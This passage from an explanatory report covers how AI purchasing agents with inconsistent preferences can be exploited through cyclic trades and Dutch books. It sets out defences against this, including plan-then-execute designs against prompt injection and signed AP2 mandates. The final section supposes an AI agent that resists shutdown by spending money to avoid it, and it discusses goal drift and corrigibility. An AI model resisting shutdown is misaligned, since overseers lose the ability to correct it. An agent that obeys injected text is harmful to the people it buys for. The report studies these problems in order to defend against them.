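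A wholesaler can get around the rule by changing the goods slightly, such as by giving contract A a new number or making delivery an hour later, so that the scaffold no longer recognises it. The scaffold could treat a contract as new only if it is better on price, delivery or cloth. The wholesaler could then include a free pencil with every swap, so that the agent never has exactly the same things twice. To stop this, the scaffold needs an upper limit on what the extra item is worth. If a pencil counts for at most 10 cents, then A, a pencil and $97 are clearly worse than A and $100. For a real improvement, such as slightly softer cloth, someone has to judge the value, and if a model does this, its judgments may again be inconsistent.

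The rule also fails when accounts are separate. In the bathrobe example, the purchasing instance ends up with one more robe and the shop with one fewer, so neither has returned to its earlier position. A record for the whole hotel shows the loss. If the hotel starts with 20 robes and $1,000, it has 19 robes and $1,010 after the shop sells one for $10. Buying the robe back for $12 would leave the hotel with 20 robes and $998, so the scaffold blocks the purchase.

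A shared record has to cover trades in progress as well as completed ones. Otherwise two instances could check it at the same moment, find nothing wrong and make conflicting trades. Software should also write the record directly from completed trades, because notes written by instances can lose entries or pick up planted ones.

The rule doesn't stop Dutch books, because every new bet changes what the agent holds. For bets, the scaffold would have to add up all the agent's bets and refuse any new one that leaves it with a certain loss. The agent that assigns 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its denial could pay 51 cents for a $1 bet on the claim, since it would gain 49 cents if the claim were true. The scaffold would then refuse to pay 51 cents for a $1 bet on the denial, because holding both bets guarantees a loss of 2 cents.

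Even this rule can block a sensible trade. Suppose the agent has paid $60 for a bet that pays $100 if a delivery arrives, and then learns of a strike at the port. Selling the bet for $40 guarantees a $20 loss, but it may be better than keeping a bet that will probably pay nothing.

### Plans fixed before the agent reads anything

Developers have proposed some designs mainly to stop prompt injection, but these also affect exploitation through inconsistency. The principle that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. In one of their six designs, called plan-then-execute, the model fixes a list of actions before it reads outside text. For the hotel's linen, the list might be:

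1. Ask three named wholesalers for a quotation for 100 sets.
2. Extract the total price from each reply.
3. Order 100 sets from the cheapest, once.

A hidden line in a quotation cannot add a fourth action, but it may still change the information that passes between actions, for instance by making a price look lower than it is. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails a day's calendar to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar could change the email's contents but not its recipient.

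A related design has the model write a complete program in advance. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, Debenedetti and colleagues implemented this in 2025 in a system called CaMeL. The program can pass untrusted text to a separate instance that has no tools. For the hotel, one instance could read each quotation and return only a number, and ordinary code could pick the lowest. The order in which the quotations arrived would then not affect the comparison.

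*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes an additional safeguard, in which software checks the plan against fixed policies before the first action and nothing can change the plan afterwards.

A fixed plan is a mechanical form of resolute choice, because the agent cannot depart from it, whether or not following it is rational. The hotel's plan ends with a single order, so the wholesaler has no opportunity to offer a swap. But if the plan were to accept any contract the agent prefers each morning, the wholesaler could again lead it through the full cycle of swaps.

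This protection makes the agent less useful as a negotiator. It can't make a counteroffer that the plan doesn't cover, or buy less after learning that the hotel has cancelled a booking, unless the manager starts a new plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this trade-off. They think general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they restrict what their agents can do. They illustrate the designs with ten case studies, including an email assistant and a booking assistant.

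### Signed purchase mandates

A hotel's own scaffold protects it only if the scaffold works. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, lets sellers and payment companies check an agent's authority too. They do this using a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the agent may buy or pay. AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two ways to use a mandate.

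When the user is present, they see the finished order and approve it. If they will be absent, they sign limits in advance in what AP2 calls an open mandate, and the agent later puts together an order and signs a closed mandate for exactly that order. The seller checks the order against the limits on items, and the company that provides the payment details checks it against the limits on payment. Ordinary code must run these checks, even if the seller uses a language model.

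AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* shows how precise the limits on items can be. In its example, the user allows one pair of shoes in either of two styles and one pair of socks. An order for one pair of each passes. An order for both styles of shoes fails, and so does one for shoes without socks. The user can also list the permitted sellers. If a seller is unsure whether an order meets the limits, it can bring the user back to approve the order.

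The hotel's manager could sign a mandate for 100 sets of linen from one of two wholesalers. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse the mandate after a successful purchase, so the agent would have no authority to pay for exchanges. If the manager instead authorised repeated payments within a $100 budget, the wholesaler could collect $1 at a time until the money ran out. A budget for several purchases also needs a running total of all payments, because each seller sees only its own orders.

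One weakness for this purpose is that the seller checks the limits on items. In the linen example, the wholesaler who benefits from a bad order also decides whether it passes. The signed documents would give the hotel evidence in a dispute but might not prevent the loss.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) identify the broader problem that a valid signature doesn't guarantee that a purchase reflects what the user wanted, because someone may have manipulated the agent before it signed. They list 48 threats to version 0.2 and rate eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated all eight on their own test system because they found no complete public deployment to examine. Their threats concern attacks such as prompt injection and manipulated tools, but a valid signature also doesn't guarantee that the agent's preferences were consistent. If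 the mandate permits both A and B, the wholesaler can list the worse contract first, and the agent's signature will be valid whichever it picks.

In April 2026, Google released version 0.2 of AP2, which lets agents make purchases while the user is absent, and said it was donating the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes standards. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on April 28 that it would develop specifications for purchases by agents, drawing on AP2 and a related proposal from Mastercard.

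### How the remedies compare

The table includes asking related questions together, which removed most of the conflict in GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts.

| Remedy | Inconsistency it addresses | Evidence | Cost in flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related questions in one prompt | Conflicting probabilities | Tests on forecasts | Someone must know which questions are related |
| Andrews's penalties | Conflicting probabilities, purchases and bets | Proposal without training experiments | May discourage caution about unknown risks |
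| Training against a trader | Conflicts between negations and between wordings | Tests on small models | Weights need adjusting for each size of model, or answers may become empty or overconfident |
| Price and spending limits | Any, up to the limit | Calculated for the bargaining game | Rejects some good deals |
| Refusing to come back poorer | Circles of trades | Worked example | Blocks some justified reversals |
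| Record shared by all instances | Conflicting prices and lost refusals | Worked example | Instances must wait for one another |
| Human approval | Any that the person notices | Used in Project Vend with other changes | Slow, and people tire |
| Fixed plan | Departures from the plan | Case studies on prompt injection | Little room to bargain or adapt |
| Purchase mandate | Trades outside the signed limits | Security tests by Aviv and colleagues | The user must state the limits in advance |

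A hotel starting today would benefit most from the limits in code, the shared record and a cumulative threshold for approval, because it can inspect all three and doesn't need access to the model's training. Required procedures helped similarly in Project Vend, while the AI manager helped much less. The random-number tool from Foster's experiments solves the separate problem of predictability. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper's repair, which according to Andrews adjusts a model's answers after it gives them, belongs with the remedies for judgments.

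### Whether steadier agents are safer

An agent that counterparties cannot divert from its goals may also be harder for its owners to correct. Menon and colleagues, who study goal drift, raise this concern and argue that agents' inability to pursue goals steadily over long tasks currently limits the danger from deceptive or manipulative ones. An agent without this weakness might also lack corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Goldstein suggests that people could exploit a similar weakness to drain a hostile system's resources with circular trades.

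The first reason to make agents reliable is that anyone can exploit such a weakness. Menon and colleagues note that pressure can also push a drifting agent into harmful actions, and that the agent may mistake a temporary sub-goal for its main goal. A wholesaler who wants the hotel's money has more reason to look for these faults than the hotel's manager does.

Their experiments also suggest that agents that are easy to push off their goals are not necessarily easier to correct. When the researchers changed the agents' original instructions, GPT-5.1, which had resisted drift best, switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that did not reason first had both drifted in other tests, but neither switched. The test involved no threat of shutdown and gave the agents no warning of the change, so a more capable agent might still resist correction.

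The objection applies to some remedies more than others. Making an agent's probabilities consistent does not change its goals, although it may help the agent achieve them. A spending limit restricts an agent whatever its goal, so it makes a bad agent less effective. Training a model to hold on to its goals carries the most risk, since nobody can be sure that it has learned the right ones. Andrews stresses that consistency largely leaves open what an agent values, and cites a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues that found larger models had increasingly coherent preferences and some unappealing goals. Later tests found considerable incoherence, so researchers still dispute how coherent these preferences are.

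The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes making agents consistent about their work but not about when people shut them down. The agent would have preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but not between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths. Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent would choose at random between outcomes of different lengths, and would keep doing so however much better one became.

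This gap matters because a complete ranking tends to give an agent a reason to care about shutdown. Even if it happened to be indifferent between stopping on Friday and running for another week, a slightly more productive second week would tip the balance. With some further conditions, Thornley derives that the proposed agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions change the probability of each shutdown time. Suppose the hotel's agent can spend $10 of the hotel's money to make a shutdown on Friday less likely:

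| | Chance of shutdown on Friday | Savings if shut down on Friday | Savings if it runs another week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 50% | $100 | $300 |
| Resist | 1% | $90 | $290 |

An ordinary agent that maximises expected savings resists shutdown, because resisting raises its expected savings from $200 to $288. Thornley's agent compares the savings for each shutdown time separately. Resisting costs $10 at either shutdown time, so the agent allows the shutdown. It still works to save money, because it prefers higher savings for any given shutdown time.

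However, gaps in preferences leave an agent open to the scheme in which the hotel swapped cotton for bamboo and then bamboo for more expensive cotton. Thornley's agent might exchange a plan to run for two weeks and save $300 for a plan to run for one week and save $100, and then exchange that for a plan to run for two weeks and save $200. Neither exchange goes against its preferences, but together they cost the hotel $100. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, and that it doesn't matter whether philosophers consider this rational as long as developers can train agents to do it. A scaffold that keeps a lasting record of the options the agent has given up could also enforce the look-back rule.

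Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents with a method that gave them less reward when they repeatedly chose the same running time. The agents could not see their earlier choices, so their best strategy was to choose at random. A developer who combined this method with consistency training would have to be careful about which choices to penalise. Andrews's penalty on purchases is zero only when a single utility function fits all the choices, and such a function ranks every pair of options. If applied to choices between different shutdown times, such a penalty could train away the gap in preferences that is meant to keep the agent from resisting shutdown.
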